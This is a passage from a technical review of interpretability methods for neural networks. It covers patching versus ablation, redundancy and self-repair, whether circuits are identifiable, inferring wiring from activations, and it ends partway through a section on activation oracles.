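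The problem in the example is easy to fix. Patching $u$ or $w$ alone has no effect, and the weights show that nothing reads $u$. In a real model, one can likewise use the downstream weights to split a direction into a part that later layers read and a part that they do not. This is harder when the later layers are nonlinear and read a direction weakly rather than not at all.

### When patching and ablation disagree

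Researchers often treat patching and ablation as two ways to measure the same thing. Khemais shows that they measure different quantities, even in an idealised network in which each component simply adds an amount to an output score. Suppose that component $i$ adds $\beta_i\alpha_i(x)$ on input $x$, and that the sign of the total determines the answer. Patching the component from input $A$ into input $B$ changes the score by

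$$\beta_i\big(\alpha_i(A)-\alpha_i(B)\big), \quad\text{whereas ablating it on } B \text{ changes the score by}\quad -\beta_i\,\alpha_i(B).$$

If two components each contribute 1 on $A$ and −½ on $B$, the scores are 2 and −1. Patching either one into $B$ raises the score from −1 to ½ and flips the answer. Ablating either one raises it only to −½, which leaves the answer unchanged. A researcher who used only patching would conclude that each component controls the decision, and one who used only ablation would conclude that neither matters.

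Khemais found this pattern in a trained network too. He trained small transformers to look up the value that belongs to a key. A marker showed whether the prompt contained the key itself or a disguised version that the network had to translate back first. In one network, patching the output of the first MLP block between prompts in the two formats flipped the answer 85% of the time. But after he ablated the weights feeding the same place, the network still correctly answered 57% of prompts in the format that had received the patch.

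Ablation can also make such a network treat both formats alike, which Khemais calls conditional collapse. If the original scores on a matched pair of inputs are $g_A>0$ and $g_B<0$, the ablated scores both equal $(g_A+g_B)/2$ exactly when the amounts removed on the two inputs sum to zero and nothing that remains distinguishes the inputs. In the idealised network, all ablations that meet these conditions produce the same collapse.

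One of Khemais's five trained networks didn't behave like this. Removing a direction from one attention head made the network wrongly translate on 93% of prompts that displayed the real key. Removing that direction along with part of the same layer's MLP instead made the network fail to translate, so it used 97.7% of disguised keys as displayed. The two results support opposite conclusions about what the head does, so at least one of the experiments must have violated the conditions. This may be partly because the MLP takes the head's output as input, so the two components are not independent.

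One can check for this by comparing two predictions of an ablation's effect, one that keeps the MLP's activations as they were and one that recomputes them. Across 39 ablations, the larger the gap between the two predictions, the worse the idealised model tended to predict the network's answers (a rank correlation of −0.83). Khemais first saw a clean threshold in 14 of these ablations, but it disappeared when he added the other 25, so the gap is a useful warning sign without a safe cut-off.

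*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) finds a similar problem in activation patching. The effect that patching assigns to a component includes interactions with the states of other components. These interactions become negligible if the network is almost linear between the original and patched activations. Smaller patches make this more likely, but they behave like gradients and cannot show what happens after a large change. The paper reports that each natural remedy fails in its own predictable ways.

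### Redundant paths

Redundancy is the best-understood cause of missing edges. Chen and colleagues use "noising" to mean putting corrupted activations into a normal run. Noising misses edges of OR gates, whose inputs are redundant, while the reverse, denoising, finds all of them. With noising, a search that deletes edges one at a time, such as ACDC, finds part of the gate, because deleting one redundant edge makes the next one necessary. Gradient estimates score all the edges in the intact network, where none of the redundant ones matters, so in Chen and colleagues' analysis they find none of the gate's edges.

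They fix this by running the search in both directions and combining the results, as they did on GPT-2 small. The two circuits must be about the same size, or comparing them will mislabel the edges of what they call ADDER gates, where each sender contributes its own share. Running both searches adds little computation, much less than testing every combination of edges would. In the resulting circuits, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, while AND gates joined paths for different functions.

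Testing in both directions still misses some redundancy. Suppose a unit fires when at least two of its three senders are on. Turning off one sender when all three are on doesn't change whether the unit fires, and neither does turning on one when all three are off. Detecting this redundancy requires changing more than one sender at a time, and generally nobody knows in advance which ones to change together.

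### Compensation by later layers

Backup paths can also stay inactive until another part of the network fails, which researchers call self-repair or the Hydra effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies a well-known case in GPT-2 small, using the same kind of Mary-and-John sentences as Chen and colleagues. Three attention heads normally provide much of the signal for writing "Mary". The model scores the right name 2.57 higher than the wrong one, and ablating all three heads changes that difference by only 0.28, because eight documented backup heads make up for the loss. Ablating the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

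Gong and colleagues prove that this can defeat any method that scores units one at a time in the intact network. A perfectly dormant backup and a completely irrelevant unit can have the same activation and gradient, and ablating either one can have no effect. They behave differently only after the primary heads are removed. The two units must still differ somewhere in the weights, because the weights determine what happens after the removal. So the proof rules out a large class of interventions and gradient methods, but not a method that reads the weights.

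Their repair is to measure each head's ablation effect twice, with and without the primary heads, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. They scored methods by the probability of ranking a true backup above another head, with 0.5 being chance:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG, intact network | 0.581 |
| Single ablation, intact network | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching, intact network | 0.650 |
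| Best gradient method, intact network | 0.665 |
| Growth in ablation effect | 0.941 |

Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the score to about 0.40, so the score depends on which heads are removed and not just on the disruption. A gradient version of the same before-and-after comparison scored 0.938. The earlier methods lacked evidence from the damaged network, and it mattered little whether they used exact ablations or estimates. However, the researcher must already know the primary heads. Finding the full topology would require repeating the procedure for every set of units that might have a backup.

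*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that in many cases the apparent backups are already active in the intact model, where they push against the main components, rather than being activated by the deletion. On this account, deleting a main component removes what the backups were reacting to, so their opposition disappears and the output recovers.

To test this, they had to deal with the fact that results depend on the kind of ablation. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, the "core", accounted for more than half of the total effect on the verdict. If a core neuron's activations on the two statements are $a$ and $a'$, they set it to

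$$a(\lambda)=\frac{a+a'}{2}-\frac{\lambda}{2}(a'-a).$$

The dose $\lambda$ is 1 in the normal run, 0 when the neuron no longer distinguishes the statements, and −1 when it has the other statement's value. Every common ablation corresponds to some dose, but usually not one the researcher chose. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. One researcher might "remove" the neuron by setting it to 2, the average, which is a dose of 0. Another might remove it by setting it to zero, which is a dose of −2 and goes well past the value for the false statement.

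For doses between −1 and 1, the contribution of a later unit $r$ to the verdict followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda)=\mathrm{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda.$$

A unit that switched on only when the core failed would have stayed flat and then risen. Of the 81 later directions Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and in 52 of these the slope was negative, which makes them counterweights to the core. They had selected directions connected with words for truth and falsity, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere. But lines fitted to three doses predicted the held-out doses, and on the GPT-2 naming task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, all as counterweights.

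These results don't rule out dormant backups of the kind in Gong and colleagues' proof, but they weaken the case that self-repair requires a special emergency mechanism. They also give the argument from the weights some practical support. Using only the weights, Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the direction the core writes to the residual stream matches the directions each later unit reads. This measure's rank correlation with the measured strength of the coupling was between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. However, it covers only the direct path, and it tracked the units' ordinary effects on the verdict about equally well. It also doesn't give the sign of the coupling, so Ahmad and colleagues still needed interventions to tell which units oppose the core and which reinforce it.

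## Whether there is only one circuit graph to find

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if perfect data would leave only one possible value for it. Similarly, a circuit is identifiable from given evidence, such as the network's outputs on a set of inputs, if only one subgraph meets the criteria for a circuit. It also counts as identifiable if several subgraphs meet the criteria but differ only in ways that don't matter, such as how the neurons are numbered. If the circuit is not identifiable, a search will still return one, but another search could return a different one that is equally valid.

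### Counting the circuits in small networks

The example network with hidden units $h_1$, $h_2$, $h_3$ and $r$ is small enough that every candidate circuit can be checked. Its weighted graph has ten edges, so there are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ ways to choose which edges to keep. If a circuit only has to output $x_1$ on all four inputs, 376 of them pass. Three of the ten edges lead into or out of $h_3$, which never fires, so keeping or cutting them doesn't affect whether a circuit passes. The other seven edges allow 128 combinations, of which 47 pass.

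Preferring small circuits leaves two candidates with two edges each. One runs from $x_1$ through $h_1$ to $y$, and the other runs from $x_1$ through $h_2$ to $y$. Swapping $h_1$ and $h_2$ leaves the network unchanged, so only an arbitrary rule could choose between the two circuits.

Stricter tests quickly reduce the number of circuits that pass. One such test also requires a circuit to match the whole network whenever a researcher sets $h_1$, $h_2$ or both to 0 or 1. If $x_1$ is 1 and the researcher sets $h_1$ to 0, the network still outputs 1 because of $h_2$, but the circuit through $h_1$ outputs 0 and fails. Only eight circuits pass, and all of them contain the same seven edges. Setting $h_3$ to 1 as well shows that its outgoing edge belongs in the circuit, which leaves four. Patching between the four inputs can't determine whether the two edges into $h_3$ belong, since $h_3$ stays off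 with or without them, but inspecting the weights determines this immediately.

Trained networks have the same problem. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* credits Méloux and colleagues with showing in 2025 that several circuits in one network can implement the same input-output mapping. They considered two ways of explaining small multi-layer perceptrons. One is to look for a circuit first and then for an algorithm that describes it. The other is to start with an algorithm and look for a part of the network that behaves like it. Neither method guaranteed a single explanation.

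*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* is part of a blog series, "Which Circuit is it?", that looks for circuits in a network trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. With two hidden layers of two neurons each, the network is small enough to test every subset of neurons and edges. Several sets of neurons gave the right answer on all four inputs, and many of these were not subsets of one another. Adding noise to the inputs, or replacing a 1 with a 10, did not distinguish the two best candidates, but interventions on single neurons slightly favoured one of them.

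The fourth entry then used four counterfactual tests based on activation patching. Two of them patch the circuit's activations into another run, to check whether clean activations restore the right answer in a corrupted run and whether corrupted activations destroy it in a clean run. Several candidates scored perfectly on both. The other two tests patch everything outside the circuit. If clean activations there restore the answer without the circuit, the circuit is incomplete, and if corrupted activations there destroy the answer, the circuit depends on the rest of the network. Number 34 was the only winner on these two tests.

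That settled the neurons but not the edges, because the same neurons can be connected in several ways and the top variants all had the same score. The series' author, unruly abstractions, suggests that methods based on activations may have reached their limit and promises to look at the weights next, but none of the four entries published by late March 2026 is about weights. The evidence for such a limit is also incomplete, because the tests swap the activations of whole groups of neurons, which is a coarse way to compare edges. Patching single edges might have separated some of the variants.

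### How much the researcher's choices matter

Nobody can enumerate the circuits in a language model, because even GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges when the nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, which gives $2^{32{,}491}$ possible subgraphs. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked the more practical question of whether two competent analysts using the same tool on the same model would find the same circuit. The question was prompted by European rules on documenting high-risk AI systems.

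The test used the familiar task of completing sentences about Mary and John. Mahale varied seven choices, including the kind of ablation, the source of the corrupted prompts, the metric and the rule for deciding the circuit's size, and took every option from a published implementation. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, for a total of 3,218 different circuits. The median pair shared 4% of the edges found in either circuit. Conclusions about where the model does the task also conflicted, with 48% of the circuits pointing mainly to early layers and 44% to late ones.

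The 4% figure overstates the disagreement, because a circuit of 10 edges that lies entirely inside a circuit of 1,000 scores only 1%, and about a third of the circuits had just 10 edges. Mahale therefore also compared circuits of equal size. Their main layers differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits of the same sizes. The tool finds something real, but its results are not stable enough for two analysts to rely on getting the same answer. Holding any one choice constant didn't solve the problem. The metric mattered most, and holding it constant lowered the disagreement over a broader description, which included the circuit's size, from 73% to 59%.

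Circuits with different edges might still do the same thing. Mahale cites work by Bayat Makou and colleagues, who kept a task the same while changing the statistics of its inputs, and found different-looking circuits that implemented the same computation. But the behaviour of the circuits Mahale compared agreed barely more than chance would predict, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

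Some of this disagreement would be likely even if the network had a definite structure, because the kind of patching and the use of gradients affect which redundant edges a search finds. The study also covers only one model and one task. It is good evidence that current practice does not identify a single circuit, but much weaker evidence that no well-defined graph exists.

### Aligning any algorithm with any network

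The algorithm a network carries out may be even harder to identify than its circuit. Researchers often test a proposed algorithm by causal abstraction, which matches the algorithm's variables to parts of the network's activations so that intervening on either has the same effect. They set a variable in the algorithm to the value it has on another input, make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether the two outputs agree. The share of cases in which the outputs agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

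The match depends on an alignment map $\phi$, which rewrites a layer's activations $h$ in new coordinates. If the coordinates $S$ stand for the variable, and $\tilde h$ is the activation on the other input, the intervention produces

$$h'=\phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h)_{[S\leftarrow\phi(\tilde h)_S]}\big).$$

Most researchers require the map $\phi$ to be linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if $\phi$ can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves the task. The proof also assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, that no layer gives two inputs the same activations, that every output can be reached from some state of each layer, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

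The result holds under these assumptions because the map itself can carry out the algorithm. A layer's activations determine which input produced them, so $\phi$ can use them to look up the value that the algorithm's variable would have. Every output is reachable, so $\phi^{-1}$ can then send each swapped combination to a state that gives the answer the algorithm requires.

Sutter and colleagues found that such maps can also be learned in practice, even for networks that can't do the task. They used a version of the Mary-and-John task and an algorithm that first determines the order of the names. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. At every size, nonlinear maps perfectly aligned the algorithm with untrained, randomly initialised models. The two smallest models never learned the task, even after full training.

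The choice of map also changes where a variable seems to be. A small network was trained to judge whether two pairs of items either both contained equal items or both contained unequal items. With linear maps, the relevant variables seemed harder to find by the third layer, but with nonlinear maps the accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer.

Demanding held-out tests are a partial defence against these spurious alignments, because they can expose a map that has memorised its answers. When Sutter and colleagues tested the language-model maps on names absent from the maps' training data, accuracy was low. Linear maps also followed the models' actual progress on the task more closely. But Sutter and colleagues could not give a principled reason to prefer linear maps, and even these sometimes scored higher than the model itself. The whole procedure consists of interventions, so intervening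 does not remove the need for assumptions about how networks represent information.

### When behaviour determines the weights

The results for the weighted graph between neurons are much more encouraging. Reordering the neurons in a layer never changes a ReLU network's outputs. Neither does multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number $c$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. Both changes preserve which neurons are connected. If no other changes to the weights left the outputs the same, the network's input-output behaviour would determine its wiring completely.

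Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, proved that some networks are unique in this sense. They constructed one for every architecture that has a single output, at least two neurons in each hidden layer, and no layer wider than the one before it. Apart from degenerate cases, any other network with the same architecture and the same outputs is a reordered and rescaled copy. The proof doesn't show that most networks are like this.

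Rolnick and Körding (*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, 2019) went further and recovered weights using only a network's outputs on inputs they chose. A ReLU network's output is made of flat pieces that meet at folds, and each fold marks the inputs at which some neuron switches on or off. The fold for a first-layer neuron is straight, and its position gives the neuron's weights up to scaling. The fold for a neuron in a later layer bends where it crosses the fold of a neuron in an earlier layer.

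A second-layer neuron's fold bends where it crosses a first-layer neuron's fold, and the bend reveals the weight between the two neurons. Suppose the second-layer neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)+w\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1)$. When $x_1$ is negative, its fold is the horizontal line $x_2=1$. When $x_1$ is positive, its fold is the line $x_2=1-wx_1$ (as long as $x_2$ is positive), which has slope $-w$. Rolnick and Körding's algorithm finds folds by searching along lines through the input space, then follows them to their intersections, one layer at a time.

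They proved that this recovers the architecture and all hidden weights, up to reordering and scaling, if the folds of every two connected neurons intersect and each fold visibly changes the output. In experiments they accurately recovered the first layer of networks with up to four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks, although they sometimes missed a small fraction of that layer's weights. Some of those gaps are unavoidable, because if one neuron is always off when another is on, slightly changing the weight between them doesn't affect the output.

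It is unclear how many networks meet these conditions. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, estimated how often untrained networks have symmetries other than reordering and scaling. Their experiments suggest that the chance of having no other symmetries falls towards zero as networks get deeper and rises towards one as they get wider. Checking a network layer by layer isn't enough to rule these symmetries out. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) constructs networks in which every pair of consecutive layers is identifiable but the whole network is not.

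If the example network's inputs may also be ½ and 2, only one of its 1,024 subgraphs matches the full network's outputs, so that subgraph can be identified without intervening inside the network. For example, at $x_1=½$ the network outputs 1, but either two-edge circuit outputs ½. Someone who didn't know the weights still could not tell from the outputs that $h_1$ and $h_2$ are separate neurons, because a single neuron computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1)$ could replace them both. The theorems exclude such exact duplicates as degenerate.

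So one can, in principle, recover the complete wiring between neurons without probes or internal interventions, but anyone with the network's files already has that graph. The method also needs inputs that can vary continuously, whereas a language model's users can only send it whole tokens. None of these theorems proves that a graph between learned features is unique.

### The cost of finding a circuit

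Even a unique circuit graph can be too hard to compute. For inputs of 0 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ computes "a and b", and $1-a$ computes "not a". Such units can be combined into a network in which a particular neuron fires only when the input satisfies a given logical formula. Determining whether an edge from that neuron is ever active then requires determining whether the formula can be satisfied. That problem is NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

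Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved that many natural circuit-discovery problems in multi-layer perceptrons, such as finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour, are intractable in the worst case. Many remain intractable even if an approximate answer is enough. These limits apply to any method, whether or not it uses interventions, but trained networks may be easier than the worst case.

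Finding a circuit that meets weaker requirements can take little computation. Suppose a researcher wants a circuit that works on a given list of inputs and contains at least one neuron it can't do without. Deleting neurons one by one until the behaviour fails, then restoring the last one, produces such a circuit in at most as many steps as there are neurons. But the result depends on the order of deletion. In the example, deleting either $h_1$ or $h_2$ first makes the other indispensable.

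### Does the graph need to be unique?

An explanation can be useful without being the only one. Either two-edge circuit in the example correctly predicts the output on all four inputs, which is enough for some purposes. It is not enough for control, because deleting the circuit through $h_1$ to remove the behaviour would leave the behaviour unchanged.

Another option is to treat equivalent explanations as one. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, argue that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation, and study when interpretations of different networks are equivalent. This option would help with circuits that differ only in appearance, but not with Mahale's, whose behaviour agreed barely more than chance would predict.

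Stricter criteria can also restore uniqueness, as they did in the example, where adding interventions or a wider range of inputs removed almost all the candidates. However, a criterion can do this arbitrarily. A rule that always prefers the lowest-numbered neuron would select the circuit through $h_1$, but we would learn nothing about the network from it. A good criterion has to exclude circuits because they are inaccurate, for example about the effect of switching off $h_1$.

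The full topology avoids part of the problem because it includes both $h_1$ and $h_2$, along with the edges that make them redundant, so there is no need to choose between them. Once someone has fixed the units, the range of inputs and the definition of an edge, whether each edge belongs in the graph is a matter of fact, however much work it may take to check. The choice of units remains unsettled.

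## Inferring connections from recorded activity

The least intrusive way to look for a network's connections is to run it normally, record every activation, and infer from the recordings which units affect which. Neuroscientists have tried this for decades with noisy recordings of only some neurons. In artificial networks, researchers can record every activation without noise, on as many inputs as their computing resources allow. The causal hierarchy theorem implies that even unlimited recordings can't by themselves establish the effects of interventions, so every method of this kind also relies on some assumption about the network.

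### Correlation and mutual information

The simplest method computes the correlation between each pair of units over many inputs and draws an edge wherever it is strong. Correlation has no direction, but the edges can be pointed from earlier layers to later ones. The bigger problem is that two units can correlate just because they share an input. Suppose $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are independent inputs with equal variance, and two units compute $B=x_1+x_2$ and $C=x_1+x_3$. The correlation between $B$ and $C$ is ½, although neither affects the other.

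The usual correction is partial correlation, which measures how two units $X$ and $Y$ still vary together after subtracting what a third unit $Z$ predicts about each:

$$\rho_{XY\cdot Z}=\frac{\rho_{XY}-\rho_{XZ}\,\rho_{YZ}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{XZ}^2)(1-\rho_{YZ}^2)}}.$$

For $B$ and $C$, with $x_1$ as the third unit, the numerator is ½ − ½ = 0, and the false edge disappears. The same correction can also create false edges. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are unrelated, but their partial correlation given $B$ is −1, because when their sum is fixed, a higher $x_1$ means a lower $x_2$. If $X$ is an exact copy of $Z$, the formula becomes 0/0, which is undefined.

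Correlation also misses relationships that aren't linear. Mutual information covers relationships of any shape, by measuring how much one unit's value reduces uncertainty about another's:

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

A graph built from pairwise mutual information can still miss edges. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are fair coin flips and $y$ is their XOR, then $y$ shares no information with either coin alone but one bit with the two together, so the graph has no edge into $y$. Measuring larger groups of units solves this, but the number of groups grows exponentially. If one continuous activation is a reversible function of another, their mutual information is infinite, and any finite estimate depends on how coarsely the researcher rounds the values.

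### Solving for the weights

Recordings are far more useful to a researcher who knows the form of the network's equations. Suppose a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot a+b)$, where $a$ lists the activations of the $n$ neurons in the layer below. Each recording in which the neuron is active gives one linear equation for the weights $w$ and bias $b$. If the activations vary enough across recordings to make $n+1$ of these equations independent, those equations determine $w$ and $b$ exactly.

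This is the best case for recorded activity, and it requires neither probes nor interventions. But it recovers the weighted graph between neurons, which is already in the network's files. It also fails when neurons are redundant. In the example network, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are equal on every input, so the recordings fit $r=\mathrm{ReLU}(2h_1-1)$, which leaves out $h_2$, as well as they fit the true equation.

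Recordings in which the neuron is off are less informative, because they only show that $w\cdot a+b$ is zero or less. *Geometric framework to predict structure from function in neural networks* therefore separates "constrained" directions in the space of possible weights from "semiconstrained" directions, which the responses limit on only one side. To test this on recurrent networks, whose signals travel in loops, the paper used gradient descent to find about 4,500 networks with approximately the same responses. Their weights spread out much as the theory predicted.

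Training a transcoder on recordings is a looser version of the same idea, but nobody knows the right equations for learned features in advance.

### Causal discovery and determinism

Another family of methods, called causal discovery, is designed to infer the graph from conditional independence, without using the equations. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once we know the third, learning one tells us nothing more about the other. A typical algorithm starts with an edge between every two variables, then deletes the edge between any two that it finds to be conditionally independent given some set of the others.

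Some patterns reveal the direction of an edge. If $X$ and $Y$ are independent but become dependent given $Z$, as $x_1$ and $x_2$ did given their sum, then $Z$ is probably their common effect.

The method relies on two assumptions. The Markov condition requires every independence implied by the graph to hold in the data, and faithfulness requires the data to contain no others. The graph implies that two nodes are independent given a set of variables if those variables block every path between the nodes, a criterion called d-separation.

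A noisy chain satisfies both. Let $X$ be a fair coin flip, let $H$ copy $X$ with a 10% chance of error, and let $Y$ copy $H$ with the same chance of error. When $H$ is 1, $Y$ is 1 with probability 0.9 whatever the value of $X$, so the algorithm correctly deletes the edge between $X$ and $Y$. When $X$ is 1, $Y$ is 1 with probability 0.9 if $H$ is 1 and 0.1 if $H$ is 0, so the algorithm keeps the edge between $H$ and $Y$.

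Now suppose that $H$ is an exact copy of $X$. $X$ is still independent of $Y$ given $H$, but $H$ is also independent of $Y$ given $X$, because $H$ adds no information beyond $X$. The recordings are the same whether $Y$ reads $H$ or $X$. The algorithm may even delete both edges and leave $Y$ unconnected, although $Y$ depends on at least one of them.

Neural networks are an extreme case of this. Once the input is fixed, every hidden unit is constant and so independent of everything. An algorithm that may condition on the whole input will therefore delete every edge between hidden units. In the noisy chain, the errors made it possible to tell $H$ from $X$. The absence of noise in a network, normally an advantage, removes the evidence the method relies on. A researcher could add noise to the hidden units, but that would be an intervention.

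*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* concludes that no faithful causal graph exists over a network's activations. The network's computation graph is still a correct causal graph and satisfies the Markov condition, but because it isn't faithful, nobody can recover it from independences alone.

Knowing the layers helps a good deal, because the algorithm can then test each neuron's possible senders while conditioning only on the other neurons in the senders' layer. The test works as long as the activity of those other neurons doesn't determine the sender's. It fails for $h_1$ and $h_2$ in the example network, for the same reason that solving for the weights fails.

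### Factored space models

Even one deterministic relationship can prevent a graph from matching all the independences among its variables. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) shows this with an average. Let $X$ be a list of numbers, $M$ their mean, and $Z=M+N$, where $N$ is independent noise. $X$ is independent of $Z$ given $M$, and $M$ is independent of $Z$ given $X$. Under d-separation, these two facts would imply that $Z$ is independent of $X$ and $M$ jointly, which is false, so no graph with these three nodes matches all the independences.

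The example resembles interpretability, where a learned feature is a deterministic function of neurons, just as a mean is a function of a list. A graph that contains both neurons and features will generally have the same problem.

Garrabrant and colleagues replace the graph with a set of independent factors, such as separate coin flips, and treat every variable as a function of them. A variable's history is, roughly, the smallest set of factors needed to compute it. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories don't overlap. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when the variables are statistically independent in every probability distribution that keeps the factors independent.

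The independence must hold in every distribution because variables with overlapping histories can still be independent in some distributions. With two fair coins, for example, the first coin is statistically independent of the XOR of both, even though their histories overlap. This independence depends on the second coin being fair. If the second coin lands on 1 80% of the time, the XOR is 1 with probability 0.8 when the first coin is 0, and 0.2 when it is 1.

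The framework also handles the mean correctly. Suppose $X$ has two entries, so the factors are $X_1$, $X_2$ and $N$. Given $X$, the mean $M$ is constant, so its history is empty and can't overlap with that of $Z$, which makes $M$ and $Z$ independent. Given $M$, the history of $X$ is $\{X_1,X_2\}$ and the history of $Z$ is $\{N\}$, so $X$ and $Z$ are also independent.

However, this doesn't tell us whether $X$ or $H$ feeds $Y$ when $H$ copies $X$, because each is a function of the other and so they have the same history. The framework describes deterministic variables consistently, but it can't supply information missing from the recordings. A distribution can also have many factored space models, including a trivial one with a single factor. The theory covers only discrete variables. Garrabrant and colleagues express interest in using it for interpretability but don't develop that use.

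### Directed simplicial complexes

Bleher also starts from recorded activations, and builds directed simplicial complexes to record the joint effects of groups of neurons. In such a complex, an edge is an ordered pair of neurons, a triangle is an ordered triple, and so on. A group can belong only if all its smaller subgroups do, so the algorithm builds from smaller groups to larger ones. It takes a group already in the complex, suppresses all its members together, and tests whether another neuron changes significantly across the set of inputs. If it does, and the enlarged group's subgroups are all in the complex, the algorithm adds the enlarged group and records how much suppression was needed. Finding the joint effects of up to $k$ neurons on another takes on the order of $N^{k+1}$ tests, instead of $3^N$.

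The method needs more than a fixed archive of recordings, because Bleher suppresses neurons by changing the input and running the network again. He describes this step as a counterfactual in Pearl's sense.

The complexes contain information about the computation. In two networks that Bleher built by hand, he compared the complex for inputs mixing two adjacent classes with the complexes for single classes. In every case, the two closest matches were the complexes for the classes in the mixture. In trained networks, this held for three of the four mixtures. But the trained networks' complexes had up to 365 elements, compared with at most 23 in the hand-built ones. It is hard to see how a person could read a wiring diagram from such complexes in a large model.

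### Tests on systems with known wiring

Neuroscientists have tested similar methods on systems whose wiring they knew. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied popular methods of neural data analysis to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and game consoles. The study treated the chip's transistors like neurons and the games it ran, such as Donkey Kong, like behaviours. The methods found interesting structure in the data but didn't meaningfully describe how the chip organises its processing, which engineers understand completely.

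This result applies to neural networks better than most, because the simulation also provided complete recordings without noise. More data would not have helped. But Jonas and Kording wanted to recover the chip's functional organisation, which is more than a list of connections. They also disabled transistors one at a time and found some that only one game needed, although no transistor is specific to a game. Their study therefore shows that careless ablation can mislead researchers, just as recordings can.

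In *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, Das and Fiete (2020) simulated networks with many loops and tested how well sophisticated methods could infer the connections from activity. Even with unlimited data from every cell, the methods tended to infer connections between neurons that were highly correlated but not connected. This happened when the model used for inference didn't exactly match the network's real dynamics. Pushing the network far from its usual state with a simple suppressive input could reduce the error.

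Researchers can avoid this mismatch when they study the neurons of an artificial network, because they know the exact equation each neuron follows. They don't know the equations for learned features, so Das and Fiete's warning applies to the graph of features, which is the one researchers most want. *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* reports that unobserved activity distorts estimates of the coupling between neurons, especially where coupling is strong. A recording of a language model avoids this error because it includes every neuron, but a dictionary of features leaves part of the activity unexplained, and the effects of that part can look like connections between the features in the dictionary.

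Methods based on timing, such as Granger causality, also have known weaknesses. A signal $X$ Granger-causes $Y$ if adding the past of $X$ to the past of $Y$ improves predictions of $Y$. *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study* (Srinivasan and Stevens, 2011) discusses a finding by Kispersky and colleagues that the mechanisms that keep a circuit working despite disturbances also make this test fail. Complete recordings don't remove that problem. The backup heads in GPT-2 small suggest that language models have similar mechanisms.

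*Model-Free Reconstruction of Excitatory Neuronal Connectivity from Calcium Imaging Signals* covers only excitatory connections, in which one neuron makes another more active, partly because inhibition could cause errors in inferring both kinds of connection. It describes even this simplified problem as very hard, because the goal is to infer the whole connection matrix. Success in simulation also doesn't guarantee success on real recordings. *Inferring effective neuronal circuits via network flux counting* compares inferred connections with the true ones in simulated networks. For its recordings from a salamander's retina, the true wiring was unknown, so the paper treats those results as effective interactions.

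Biologists have mapped the connections between neurons in the worm *C. elegans* with electron microscopes, so its wiring can be compared with the measured influence of one neuron on another. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) activated neurons with light while recording activity throughout the worm's head, and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The results differed from predictions based on the anatomy, partly because neurons also communicate through chemicals released outside their direct connections, which the wiring diagram doesn't show. The measured map also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the anatomy did.

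This argument for interventions over both wiring diagrams and passive recording applies only partly to artificial networks. An artificial network has no hidden chemical channel, and its weights include the sign and strength of every connection, which an anatomical map largely lacks. But in artificial networks too, a list of which units are joined is not enough to predict how they influence each other.

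### Putting activations into words

Since about 2024, researchers have also trained language models to describe activations in ordinary English. Like probes, these tools don't alter the model under study, but they can give open-ended answers instead of a score.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer questions about activations taken from another model, usually one with the same original weights. The oracle's prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens, and the method adds the activations at the placeholders after an early layer. If $h_i$ is the oracle's own activation at placeholder $i$ and $v_i$ is the one to interpret, the new value is

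$$h_i'=h_i+\|h_i\|\,\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|},$$

which gives the added vector the same length as $h_i$. The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. Some asked about a model's hidden instructions, others were yes-or-no questions about a text (such as whether a review was positive), and the rest required the oracle to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the place the activations came from.

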